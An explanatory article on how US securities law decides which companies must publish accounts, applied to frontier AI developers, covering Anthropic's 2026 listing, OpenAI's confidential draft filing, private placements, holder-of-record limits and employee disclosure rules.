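# Securities disclosure law and privately held frontier AI developers

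## Who must report under US securities law, and which AI developers do

US securities law sets the terms on which companies may raise money from investors and determines which companies must publish information about themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, administers the two 1930s federal statutes at the core of this law. An issuer is a company that sells its own shares, notes or other securities. Issuers that must file regular public reports with the SEC, including audited accounts and warnings about risk, are called reporting companies. Other issuers are private companies, whatever their size, and may raise billions of dollars without publishing a balance sheet.

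The distinction matters for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them describe their own technology as potentially dangerous and make public promises about keeping it safe. Outsiders can rarely tell how much money, staff time and computing power the companies devote to those promises, and SEC filings are among the few documents whose accuracy a company's officers are legally responsible for. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all private or had a private owner until June 2026, when SpaceX, the rocket company that had acquired xAI in February, listed its shares. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19. OpenAI is still private.

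### The two statutes

The Securities Act of 1933, which Congress passed after the stock market crash of 1929, governs the sale of securities to investors. An issuer must register a sale with the SEC by filing a long disclosure document, unless the sale is exempt. Registration does not imply SEC endorsement, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor judged the accuracy of the prospectus, and that telling anyone otherwise is a crime.

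The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and mostly governs trading among investors after a company first sells its shares. By the time someone buys those shares on Nasdaq two years after the company's debut, the original prospectus is out of date, so the Act requires continuing reports.

A company can raise money under the 1933 Act without becoming subject to the 1934 Act's reporting duties. It usually does this through a private placement, a sale exempt from registration and open mostly to wealthy or institutional investors. A private placement does not by itself trigger those duties, however large it is.

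### What turns an issuer into a reporting company

Three events trigger a duty to report, and one is a registered public offering. Once the SEC has declared a registration statement effective, Section 15(d) of the 1934 Act requires the issuer to report at least until the end of that fiscal year (the company's accounting year). The duty can lapse afterwards if few holders remain. It applies whether the company sold shares or bonds.

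A company must also report if it lists securities on a national exchange, because it must first register that class of securities under Section 12(b).

The remaining trigger, Section 12(g), depends on size, and it can catch a company that has never offered anything to the public. According to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024), a company must register once its total assets exceed $10 million and any one class of its shares has at least 2,000 holders of record, or at least 500 who are not accredited investors. Accredited investors are people and institutions that meet the SEC's tests of wealth, income or financial knowledge. A holder of record is a person or entity that appears in the company's books as an owner, so that one fund with many investors behind it usually counts once, and the company may leave out employees who received their shares as pay. The accounting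 firm PwC adds that the asset test applies on the last day of the fiscal year. (Legal guides sometimes count only two triggers. The law firm Perkins Coie does so in Perkins Coie's *You’re a Public Company?*, because only a listing and the size test require registration under the 1934 Act itself; a public offering creates the duty to report by a separate route.)

Frontier developers easily exceed the $10 million asset threshold, since that sum would not pay for a serious training run. Whether they must register under Section 12(g) therefore depends on their number of holders. Revenue, market value, the number of customers and the hazards of the product are irrelevant to the test. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in June 2026 and noted that the company had not disclosed how much money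 it was making. Section 12(g) allows a company of that value to keep its earnings private if it has too few holders to trigger registration.

### What the forms contain

Form S-1 is the registration statement for a first public sale of shares. Its main part is the prospectus, which goes to investors. The prospectus describes the business, the intended use of the money, the directors and their pay, and the main owners. It also lists risk factors, which are warnings about what makes the investment risky. It includes audited accounts, normally for three years, and a narrative called management's discussion and analysis, in which executives explain the results and any known trends likely to change them. The form also includes exhibits, such as the company's charter and its most important contracts.

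Periodic reports keep this information current. The annual report, Form 10-K, repeats much of what an S-1 contains and adds another year of audited accounts. A shorter quarterly report, Form 10-Q, is required for each of the first three quarters and contains unaudited accounts, an updated discussion by management and any material changes to the risk factors. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify both reports.

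A company files Form 8-K, the current report, when a specified event occurs rather than on a fixed schedule, often within four business days. The SEC's examples include signing or ending a major contract, buying or selling significant assets, a change of auditor, a change of control, and the departure of a director or principal officer. An AI developer may therefore have to file an 8-K if its head of research resigns, depending on the post. None of the examples concerns product safety, so none covers a model that behaves dangerously in a test.

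A 2023 SEC rule comes closer, since it added material cybersecurity incidents to the events that require an 8-K filing. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could well qualify. But the rule concerns intrusions into the company's own systems, so a model that harmed someone else's systems would be a poor fit at best.

### What counts as material

Much of what goes into these forms, and nearly all of the law on securities fraud, depends on whether a fact is material. The Supreme Court set out the working definition in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries had bought about a third of TSC, and the two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of TSC's assets to National. Northway, a shareholder, complained that the document soliciting their votes left out facts about National's influence over TSC. The appeals court had treated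 a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because companies afraid of lawsuits would bury their shareholders in trivial information. Under the test it adopted, a fact is material when there is a "substantial likelihood" that it *would* matter to a reasonable shareholder. This means that disclosing the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available, even if it would not have changed anyone's decision.

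That test is hard to apply to something that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the company Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, though it was. The merger went through, and shareholders who had sold at lower prices in the meantime sued. The Court rejected Basic's argument that talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure. It applied the *TSC* standard to fraud claims and said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both how likely the event is and how large its effect on the company is expected to be.

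The Court gave no formula or threshold, but a rough calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and faces a 2 percent chance of an accident that would destroy half its value. The expected loss is 0.02 × $250 billion, or $5 billion, which is 100 times the loss from a certain fine of $50 million. On this reasoning, an unlikely catastrophe can be material when a routine penalty is not, so securities law would seem well suited to requiring warnings about severe AI risk.

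However, magnitude is measured by the effect on the investor. Harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it hurts the company through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers, and shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. For someone who owns stock only in that company, a disaster that costs the world ten times the developer's value counts no more than one that just bankrupts it. The probability is also hard to estimate because there is no long record of such accidents, and two honest executives' estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred.

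### When a company may stay silent

A company may lawfully keep a material fact to itself unless it has a duty to disclose it. The Supreme Court said in *Basic* that silence is not misleading without such a duty. Basic's mistake was to deny its merger talks when it could have declined to comment.

The rule at issue was Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general prohibition of fraud in buying and selling securities, including shares of private companies. One part of it forbids making untrue statements of material fact or leaving out material facts needed to keep a company's other statements from being misleading. For years, courts disagreed about whether a company violates this part when it says nothing on a subject that a specific disclosure rule requires it to address. The Supreme Court settled the question in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024).

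Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including a high-sulfur fuel oil. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a cap, effective in 2020, on the sulfur content of ships' fuel. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its filings. In February 2018 it announced that demand for its storage had dropped, partly because the market for the oil was shrinking, and its share price fell by about 41 percent. Moab, an investor, argued that SEC rules on management's discussion required the company to disclose this known trend, and that its silence was therefore fraud. The Court unanimously held that a pure omission cannot support a claim under that part of Rule 10b-5, even where another rule required the disclosure, though a half-truth can.

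A developer that publishes nothing about its safety budget has made no statement that an omission could make misleading. If it tells investors that its safety team has doubled in size, but not that it has taken away most of the team's computing power, the statement is true but may still be fraudulent if the missing fact is material and the company meant to deceive or was reckless about it. The decision therefore gives a cautious lawyer some reason to advise saying less about safety. That advice has limits for a reporting company, which, unlike a private company, must answer every item on the required forms. The SEC can penalize it for leaving out an item, and the 1933 Act imposes separate liability for material omissions from a registration statement.

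### Where the developers stand in December 2026

| Developer | Status | Regular reports to the SEC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet (owner of Google), Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Reporting companies, with shares on Nasdaq | Forms 10-K, 10-Q and 8-K, covering the whole group |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Reporting company since its listing in June 2026 | The same forms, with xAI inside the group |
| Anthropic | Reporting company since November 2026 | The same forms; first 10-K due by March 31, 2027 |
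| OpenAI | Private; a draft S-1 is under confidential review | None |
| Smaller US developers without a listing | Private, unless they pass the Section 12(g) thresholds | None |
| Alibaba, Baidu | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Form 20-F each year, Form 6-K in between |
| Zhipu, MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | None; they report under Hong Kong's rules |
| DeepSeek | Private | None |

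A reporting company does not necessarily publish separate accounts for AI. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were reporting companies long before they trained large models, and their reports cover groups that also sell advertising, software or groceries. SpaceX became a reporting company through one of the largest share sales ever, which raised $86.2 billion according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). Its reports combine an AI developer with a rocket and satellite business.

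The Chinese companies fall under different rules because US law treats most foreign companies as "foreign private issuers". Those with a US listing file an annual report on Form 20-F and use Form 6-K to submit what they publish at home, but they do not have to file quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. Those listed only abroad can usually avoid SEC reporting altogether. LawCast's *Section 12(g) Registration* (2021) describes two exemptions for them. One covers companies with fewer than 300 holders of record in the United States. The other applies automatically to a foreign company with no existing duty to report to the SEC, if it has its main listing abroad and publishes its home-market disclosures in English. A Hong Kong listing still produces public accounts and a prospectus, but under another regulator's rules.

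OpenAI is the largest developer that does not yet have to report. It announced on June 8, 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, and said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company." *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027 or sooner. By December 1 it expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). It was also seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having lowered both targets when demand fell short. Friar had told the Associated Press in April that OpenAI already kept "the good hygiene of a public company," for instance in how it measured revenue, but the public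 cannot check this until OpenAI files publicly.

That could be late in the process. Since 2017, the SEC's staff has let issuers of any size submit drafts for nonpublic review, provided they file publicly at least 15 days before they begin presenting the offering to investors. If OpenAI waits as long as this permits, outsiders will first see its audited accounts about two weeks before those presentations begin.

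### Anthropic's listing, step by step

Anthropic went through the same process in under six months. On June 1, 2026, it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 (Anthropic, 2026). The SEC's staff had access to the draft for 147 days before Anthropic filed a public version on October 26, with accounts that ran to June 30. A week later, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The amendment replaced the half-year figures with unaudited accounts for the nine months to September 30, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

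The SEC declared the registration statement effective on November 18. The same day, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81.3 billion. Trading was to begin on Nasdaq on November 19, and the sale was to close on November 20. When the price was set, investors had had the first public accounts for 23 days and the third-quarter figures for 16 days.

From then on Anthropic was a reporting company and had to file an 8-K whenever a listed event occurred. Its insiders also came under the 1934 Act. *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (Rao, 2026), a form that Anthropic's chief financial officer had to file, shows that he exercised options on 830,000 shares on November 27 and sold them for about $75 million. The public can therefore already follow executives' trades, but it has to wait longer for the next set of accounts, and the date depends on how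 several rules interact.

A new reporting company's first 10-Q covers the quarter after the last one in its registration statement, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quarterly reports on Form 10–Q* (2013). FindLaw (2025) has the same opening text for January 2025. Anthropic's registration statement ended with the third quarter of 2026, so the next quarter is the fourth. But companies file an annual report instead of a 10-Q for the fourth quarter, according to *Form 10-Q, for quarterly and transition reports* (2026) in eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. eCFR's *Requirements of annual reports* (2026) requires an annual report for each fiscal year after the last full one in the registration statement. Anthropic's last full year was 2025, so its first report with a fixed date is the 10-K for 2026.

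eCFR's *Form 10-K, for annual and transition reports* (2026) allows "large accelerated filers" 60 days after the end of the year to file, "accelerated filers" 75 and everyone else 90. A company of Anthropic's size would normally be in the 60-day group, but a company must first have been reporting for at least 12 months and have filed an annual report (SEC, Federal Register, 2005). Anthropic will have done neither by the end of December, and it identified itself as a non-accelerated filer on its S-1. Its annual report would therefore be due on March 31, 2027, 90 days after December 31, 2026.

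That 10-K will contain the first audited accounts for any part of 2026. It will cover the whole year, so readers can calculate the fourth-quarter figures by subtracting the nine months already published. The first 10-Q will cover January to March 2027. It is due on Monday, May 17, because its 45 days end on Saturday, May 15, and weekend deadlines move to the next business day, as PwC notes.

Because the amendment added third-quarter accounts to the prospectus, Anthropic's next accounts are not due until more than four months after the listing. If it had listed in early November using its June accounts, it would have owed a 10-Q for the third quarter before the end of the year. Anthropic may publish results earlier than required, as most listed companies do.

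Two proposals that the SEC made in May 2026 could stretch the later intervals. One would let companies file one half-year report in place of the three 10-Qs (Atkins, 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*). It was still only a proposal on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton published *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), which argues that the SEC overstated the benefits and understated the harms. If the SEC adopts the proposal in time and Anthropic takes the option, Anthropic will not have to file the report due on May 17. The other proposal would make a company wait five years instead of one before it could count as a large accelerated filer, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories*. Under the current rule, Anthropic's annual report for 2027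 should be due within 60 days of the year's end, by February 29, 2028.

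## How a private developer raises billions without publishing accounts

OpenAI faces none of the deadlines that now bind Anthropic. *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in a private funding round in March 2026. That is more than either SpaceX or Anthropic raised in its IPO, and OpenAI did not have to publish a balance sheet to raise it.

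To raise billions without publishing accounts, a private developer needs an exemption from registration under the 1933 Act for each sale of its shares, and it must stay below the holder limits in Section 12(g) of the 1934 Act. Both conditions have become easier to meet since 2012.

### The exemption for each sale

The 1933 Act exempts sales that do not involve a public offering, but it does not define "public offering". The leading case is *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953), in which a maker of animal feed had sold unregistered shares to hundreds of its employees. The Supreme Court held that the exemption depends on whether the buyers can fend for themselves. The employees, who included clerks and a stenographer, could not, because they had no access to the kind of information a registration statement would contain.

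This reasoning concerns only investors and leaves out people whom a company's product might harm, so a frontier developer can be exempt from public disclosure simply because its investors can protect themselves.

The court's standard is also vague, which makes it risky for a company raising billions to rely on. The SEC's *Private Placements* (2024) warns that an offer to even one unsuitable person may put the whole offering in violation of the Act. Since 1982 companies have therefore relied mostly on Regulation D, a set of SEC rules with objective conditions. The most important of these, Rule 506, has two versions, and a company that meets the conditions of either does not have to register the sale.

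Under Rule 506(b), a company may not advertise the offering. It may sell to any number of accredited investors and to at most 35 other people, who must know enough about finance to judge the investment or have a representative who does. The company must give these other investors a disclosure document and financial statements. It doesn't have to give accredited investors any particular document, so a company that sells only to them can negotiate with them over what to disclose.

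Rule 506(c), which Congress ordered in the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012, lets a company advertise its offering, but every buyer must be accredited and the company must take reasonable steps to verify this. According to *Rule 506 Regulation D*, a page on the SEC's website for investors, those steps could include reviewing tax returns or bank statements. Many companies found this intrusive and kept to Rule 506(b). In 2025 the SEC's staff accepted a simpler method (National Law Review, 2025). The company sets a minimum investment of $200,000 for a person or $1 million for an entity, and the buyer confirms in writing that it is accredited and that no third party is financing the minimum for the purpose of making this investment.

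The SEC's *Investor Bulletin Private Placements Under Regulation D* says that issuers may raise an unlimited amount of money under either version. It also warns buyers that they may have less information than they would about a listed stock, including about whether the price is fair.

A person qualifies as an accredited investor with an income above $200,000 in each of the last two years (or $300,000 together with a spouse), or with a net worth above $1 million, not counting their main home. People who hold certain securities licenses also qualify. Banks and insurers qualify automatically, and most other institutions need more than $5 million in assets.

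The $200,000 and $1 million figures date from 1982, and the SEC has never adjusted them for inflation. Its staff estimates that the share of US households that qualify rose from about 2 percent in 1983 to more than 18 percent in 2022. The group may grow again, since the SEC (2026) asked for comment in September on admitting people who pass an exam or hold a credential such as an accountant's license. Very large rounds depend little on individual investors, because most of the money comes from institutions that would qualify under any plausible definition.

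### What Form D makes public

The company must file a Form D notice within 15 days of the first sale under Rule 506, and anyone can read it on the SEC's website. The form lists the company's name, address and state of incorporation, and the names of its directors, executive officers and promoters. It also shows which exemption the company is using, how much it wants to raise, how much it has sold so far, how many investors have bought, and what it paid in commissions. For revenue, the company selects a broad range or another permitted answer, such as "decline to disclose."

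xAI's filings illustrate how little this amounts to. In December 2023 xAI reported that it was seeking $1 billion and had sold about $135 million. A year later it reported selling $6 billion of shares to 97 investors. From the second filing, outsiders learned the sum and the number of buyers. They did not learn who the buyers were, what price per share they had paid, what xAI earned or owed, or how it intended to divide the money between computing power, staff and safety work, because Form D has no place for any of this.

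The public may not get even these few facts. Form D is a Regulation D filing, and a company confident of its legal position can rely directly on the exemption in the 1933 Act and file nothing. A company that uses Rule 506 but fails to file the form risks an SEC penalty but keeps the exemption.

Anthropic also raised its money privately before 2026. In September 2025, for example, it raised $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation, and the public learned of the round from Anthropic's own announcement. A fuller account came only with the listing, because Form S-1 must list the securities the company sold without registration in the previous three years. Citing the prospectus, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, including $110.8 billion in the first half of that year. That six-month total was more than Anthropic raised in its public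 offering.

Shares that a private company sells in a private placement are "restricted", so the buyer generally cannot resell them for a year without registration. Startups usually add stricter terms by contract, such as a right to block any transfer. These terms help the company limit the number of names on its list of shareholders, since each resale to a new person could add one.

### The limit on holders of record

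Congress added Section 12(g) to the 1934 Act in 1964 because it considered a company with many outside owners public in substance, even if the company had never listed its shares or sold them in a registered offering. For most of the next half-century, the limit was 500 holders of record, regardless of who they were.

The JOBS Act set the present limits of 2,000 holders, or 500 who are not accredited investors. A company that reaches either limit on the last day of its fiscal year has 120 days to register, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Registration requires audited accounts and risk factors much like those in an S-1, even though the company is not selling any securities.

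The same Act removed many employees from the count. Startups pay their staff partly in shares, and under the old rule a company could reach 500 holders just by hiring. The SEC wrote the exclusion into its definition of "held of record" in 2016. It covers people who received their shares under a compensation plan in a sale exempt from registration, even after they leave the company. An outsider who buys shares from an employee does count.

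According to a 2016 SEC press release, a company must use Regulation D's definition to determine which of its holders are accredited, and must do so as of the end of its fiscal year. An investor who qualified when buying but has since lost much of their wealth may therefore count toward the limit of 500 non-accredited holders.

Pooled vehicles reduce the count further. If a corporation, partnership or trust appears on the company's books as the owner of shares, Rule 12g5-1 counts it as one holder, however many people have invested in it. This applies to venture capital funds and to special purpose vehicles, entities that usually exist only to hold shares in one company. An organizer can use a special purpose vehicle to buy a developer's shares with money from 90 people and add only one holder to the count.

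The rule has an anti-evasion clause, though no frontier developer has had to register because of it. If the company knows, or has reason to know, that a form of ownership serves "primarily to circumvent" the registration duty, it must count the people behind the vehicle. The word "primarily" narrows the clause, because a vehicle can have several legitimate purposes, such as letting the company deal with one signatory instead of 90, helping small investors reach the minimum investment together, and earning the organizer a fee. The clause also depends on what the company knows, and the company may not know about a vehicle that bought from an earlier shareholder. Congress asked in the JOBS Act whether the SEC needed more power to enforce the clause, and the SEC's staff replied in October 2012 that its existing powers were adequate.

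Many investment vehicles avoid regulation as investment companies by having no more than 100 owners. Others avoid it by accepting only "qualified purchasers", which for individuals means people with at least $5 million in investments. These vehicles can have far more owners. But interests in a vehicle are also securities, so a vehicle with too many holders can itself become a reporting company.

### A worked example

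Suppose a developer with billions of dollars in assets has one class of shares, and the following people have a stake in it on December 31.

| Group | People with a stake | Holders of record that count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current and former employees, paid in shares | 6,000 | 0 |
| 200 venture funds with 40 investors each | 8,000 | 200 |
| 50 special purpose vehicles with 90 investors each | 4,500 | 50 |
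| Early backers who hold shares in their own names | 250 | 250 |
| Outsiders who bought shares from employees | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 18,900 | 650 |

Almost 19,000 people would lose money if the company failed, but only 650 holders count toward the limits. Even if none of the 400 individuals in the last two groups were accredited, the company would be below both limits. It could add another 1,349 accredited holders before it had to publish anything.

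Before 2012, employees who held shares would have counted too, bringing the total to 6,650 against a limit of 500. Raising the limit to 2,000 would not have exempted this company without the exclusion for employees. How vehicles are counted matters almost as much. If the 50 vehicles closed and handed their shares to their members, the count would rise to 5,100 and the company would have to register by April 30.

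Real companies usually have several classes of shares, and the law counts the holders of each class separately, which tends to help the company. A mutual fund would make the contrast in the table even larger, since it might have a million customers and still count as one holder.

### Google and Facebook under the old limit

Google ended 2003 with more than 500 holders, largely because it had paid its staff in stock. The 120-day deadline to register fell on April 29, 2004, and Google filed its S-1 that day. Its founders wrote in the prospectus that the deadline had accelerated their decision to go public. If Google had not gone public, it would still have had to publish its accounts, bearing much of the cost of being a public company without the benefit of selling shares to the public.

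In January 2011 Goldman Sachs planned to pool its clients' money in a special purpose vehicle that would buy up to $1.5 billion of Facebook stock at a company valuation of $50 billion. Commentators asked whether this was a way around the 500-holder limit. Goldman then withdrew the offer from its US clients, saying that the intense press coverage might be inconsistent with the rules on private placements, which then prohibited advertising. Facebook announced the same month that it expected to pass 500 holders during 2011 anyway and would begin reporting by April 30, 2012. It filed its S-1 on February 1, 2012, about two months before the JOBS Act became law.

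Both companies could probably have waited under the present rules, since so many of their holders were employees. But private capital has also grown since then, so the JOBS Act is not necessarily the main reason OpenAI could stay private for so long. Google had raised only a few tens of millions of dollars from investors before it listed. Private investors can now fund a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars without a listing, and the Act's higher limit on holders allows such a company to accept the money without publishing accounts.

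### OpenAI's position

OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion when it submitted its draft, does not publish its list of shareholders. It has not registered under Section 12(g), which suggests that it remains below the limits. Its ownership is concentrated. After a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft, each a single holder of record, together owned just over half of the company.

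OpenAI also controls who can become a shareholder. In August 2025 it warned the public that it would not recognize any sale of its equity made without its written consent, including sales through special purpose vehicles. Employees who want cash can sell through tender offers, in which the company arranges for approved buyers to purchase their shares. Wheatley reports that OpenAI planned one in June 2026 at its current valuation, and that a source expected it to relieve some of the pressure for a way to sell. Pressure from wealthy staff who could not sell their shares was once a strong reason for a company to go public. A tender offer lets them sell without a prospectus, and if a few large funds buy the shares, the number of shareholders hardly changes.

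### What the SEC sees in a confidential draft

The JOBS Act first let companies with less than $1 billion in annual revenue submit a draft registration statement confidentially, and five years later the SEC's staff opened the procedure to issuers of any size. The company sends a nearly complete S-1 through the SEC's electronic filing system, which withholds it from public view. The staff usually sends written comments after about four weeks. The company answers them and submits a revised draft, and this repeats until the staff has no further questions.

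The SEC's staff can therefore already read OpenAI's audited accounts, its risk factors, its executives' pay and its description of its main contracts. The staff checks whether the draft meets the disclosure rules, not whether the company's models are safe. If the draft contains little about safety spending, the staff has no reason to ask for more unless a rule requires it or the omission would make the draft misleading.

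OpenAI's public notice, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), consists of a few sentences and a legal paragraph invoking Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned offering without the announcement counting as an offer to sell. The notice contains no financial figures. OpenAI wrote that it expected the news to leak and was "just announcing it".

OpenAI chooses many of the other figures about it that reach the public. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a conference in September that revenue from business customers had grown 32 percent from June to July, according to Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. That growth rate is hard to interpret without the starting amount. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, reports that critics have also questioned OpenAI's "ambiguous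 annualised figures". An annualized figure typically projects the revenue of a short period over a year, which makes a fast-growing company's revenue look higher than it has been. An S-1 must include accounts that show what the company actually earned in each period.

Large investors can see some of a company's confidential information before the public does. Since 2019, SEC rules have let any issuer sound out big institutions before its public filing. Parekh writes that much of Anthropic's headline data had already come out through leaked drafts and the company's investor day. Anthropic showed investors third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, but the S-1 it published on October 26 left that quarter blank.

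Some of the confidential documents become public later. A company has to release its earlier drafts when it files publicly, so readers can compare versions and see, for instance, whether a warning about dangerous models became stronger or weaker. The SEC releases its staff's comments and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after the registration statement takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. Those letters should show whether the staff asked about safety. OpenAI's equivalent documents will stay confidential as long as it puts off its public filing, and perhaps permanently if it abandons the offering.

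### Why OpenAI is waiting

The reason OpenAI gave in its June notice was that some plans were easier as a private company, but it did not say which. It called the choice a complicated set of tradeoffs and said the draft gave it the option of listing sooner.

Later explanations for OpenAI's delay in going public have varied. At the end of June, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September Altman told *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and he ruled out 2026. According to Estrada's account of the interview, he first wanted to deal with what safety and alignment would require and how companies and governments could work together. Kitson links the delay to the market, after Anthropic's shares sold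 for less than expected. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Altman had ruled out 2026 two months before Anthropic listed.

The argument that staying private helps safety has some force. A listed company that stopped a major training run for a month would have to explain any material effect on its results, and shareholders might sue if its share price fell. A private company can settle the matter with a few large investors. But without published accounts, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is using the extra time for safety work or for building products. Even published accounts would help only if they reported safety spending separately.

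OpenAI's need for money may limit how long it can delay listing more than the law does. Kitson reports that OpenAI is losing billions of dollars a month. In September it began a private round with a target of $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it has since scaled the round back. Some advisers described an unprecedented lack of interest among wealthy private clients, and OpenAI finds it hard to borrow cheaply without an official credit rating. In April, Friar had already made the case for listing, saying that public markets are "much bigger than the private markets", according to ABC News.

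OpenAI's current plan is to list by the end of June 2027 at the latest. If it lists then and publishes its accounts 24 days before trading begins, as Anthropic did, the public will first see the accounts in early June, about a year after the SEC's staff did.

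## What private investors and partners' filings reveal

The public is still waiting for OpenAI's accounts, but the company's investors, lenders and employees can already receive some of the same information if they agree to keep it confidential. Some of it becomes public anyway through leaks, lawsuits and the reports of listed companies that do business with private developers.

### The documents of a private funding round

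A company can negotiate with accredited investors over disclosure, but startup lawyers mostly begin from the same templates, so the documents differ little from one round to the next.

| Document | Contents | Who normally sees it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pitch deck | Slides on the product, its growth and the company's plans | Anyone the company hopes will invest |
| Data room | An online folder of contracts, accounts and internal records | Serious bidders who have signed a confidentiality agreement |
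| Purchase agreement | The price, and warranties: the company's formal statements about its own condition | The company, the buyers and their lawyers |
| Disclosure schedule | Every exception to those warranties | The same people |
| Offering memorandum | A description of the business and its risks, much like a prospectus | Buyers in wider offerings, such as a bank's wealthy clients |
| Investors' rights agreement | Continuing rights to accounts, budgets and inspections | The larger investors |

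Companies are often more candid in the disclosure schedule than in the other documents. A company that warrants that nobody is suing it must list any existing lawsuits in the schedule, because buyers can claim damages for omissions. The standard warranties cover accounts, lawsuits, ownership of technology and compliance with the law. They don't cover the size of a safety team or its share of computing power, though a buyer could negotiate for a warranty that did.

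After buying shares, the larger investors typically receive annual and quarterly accounts and the next year's budget, and they may question the company's officers. The budget is the most likely place to find a figure for safety spending, but the company decides how detailed it is. The company can usually withhold trade secrets and refuse information to competitors, which could include several of the biggest investors in AI. Funds may pass summaries to their own backers. Fortune (2026) reports that Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, sent his fund's backers a letter apologizing for how "foolhardy" the investment looked. The public knows about the letter because he mentioned it.

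State law gives shareholders two more rights. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose charters name a public purpose alongside profit. At least every two years, such a company must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has served that purpose, but the statute does not require it to publish the statement or include a safety budget in it. Shareholders with a proper purpose may also inspect corporate records. Since 2025 that right has mostly covered formal documents such as board minutes and annual accounts, and the company can insist on confidentiality.

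### What employees must receive

Employees are usually the largest group entitled to see a private company's accounts. Rule 701 lets a private company issue shares to its staff as pay without registering them, up to limits that depend on the company's size. Once the shares sold this way exceed $10 million in 12 months, the company must give recipients financial and other disclosure, according to the SEC's *Employee Benefit Plans* (2024). The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the threshold was $5 million until July 2018.

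The Rule 701 disclosure package consists of the share plan, a summary of its terms, a description of the investment's risks and financial statements, according to DLA Piper's *SEC issues new and revised guidance related to Rule 701* (2026). The financial statements need not be audited. Employees must receive the package a reasonable time before the sale, which for a stock option means before they exercise it, so someone can hold options for years without seeing a balance sheet. A company that fails to inform every buyer in time can lose the exemption for the entire offering, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Adopts Final Rule Solicits Comments to Modernize Compensatory Related Offerings*.

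A successful frontier developer easily passes Rule 701's $10 million threshold. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified at a trial in May 2026 that he alone had sold more than that amount of his shares, The Verge reported (Lopatto and Field, 2026). A developer can avoid Rule 701 for accredited employees by selling to them under Regulation D, but junior employees often do not qualify.

The SEC has enforced Rule 701 at least once against a well-known startup. Mondaq's *Private company fined for failure to comply with Rule 701* describes how Credit Karma, a personal finance company, issued options above the old threshold without giving employees the required financial statements and risk factors. The SEC fined it $160,000.

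Rule 701 therefore covers many of the people Section 12(g) excludes, such as the 6,000 employees in the worked example above. They would still not learn what the company spends on safety, because the rule requires only ordinary financial statements, which need not separate safety from other research. Companies also tend to require a password and a confidentiality agreement to view the disclosures. An employee who suspects a violation of securities law may give the documents to the SEC, but has much less protection if they give them to a newspaper.

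### OpenAI's "donation" warning

In August 2018, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk a term sheet for OpenAI LP, the for-profit partnership through which OpenAI, then a nonprofit, planned to raise money. TechYes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026), a copy of The Verge's list of trial exhibits, describes a well-known warning in a large purple box at the top of the term sheet. The warning was that investors could lose everything and would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most work.

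The terms below the box had more legal force than the warning inside it. OpenAI's duty to its mission took precedence over profit, the partnership could put all its cash into research, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duties to the nonprofit alone. heise online's *Investments are donations* reported that OpenAI later displayed the same warning on its website.

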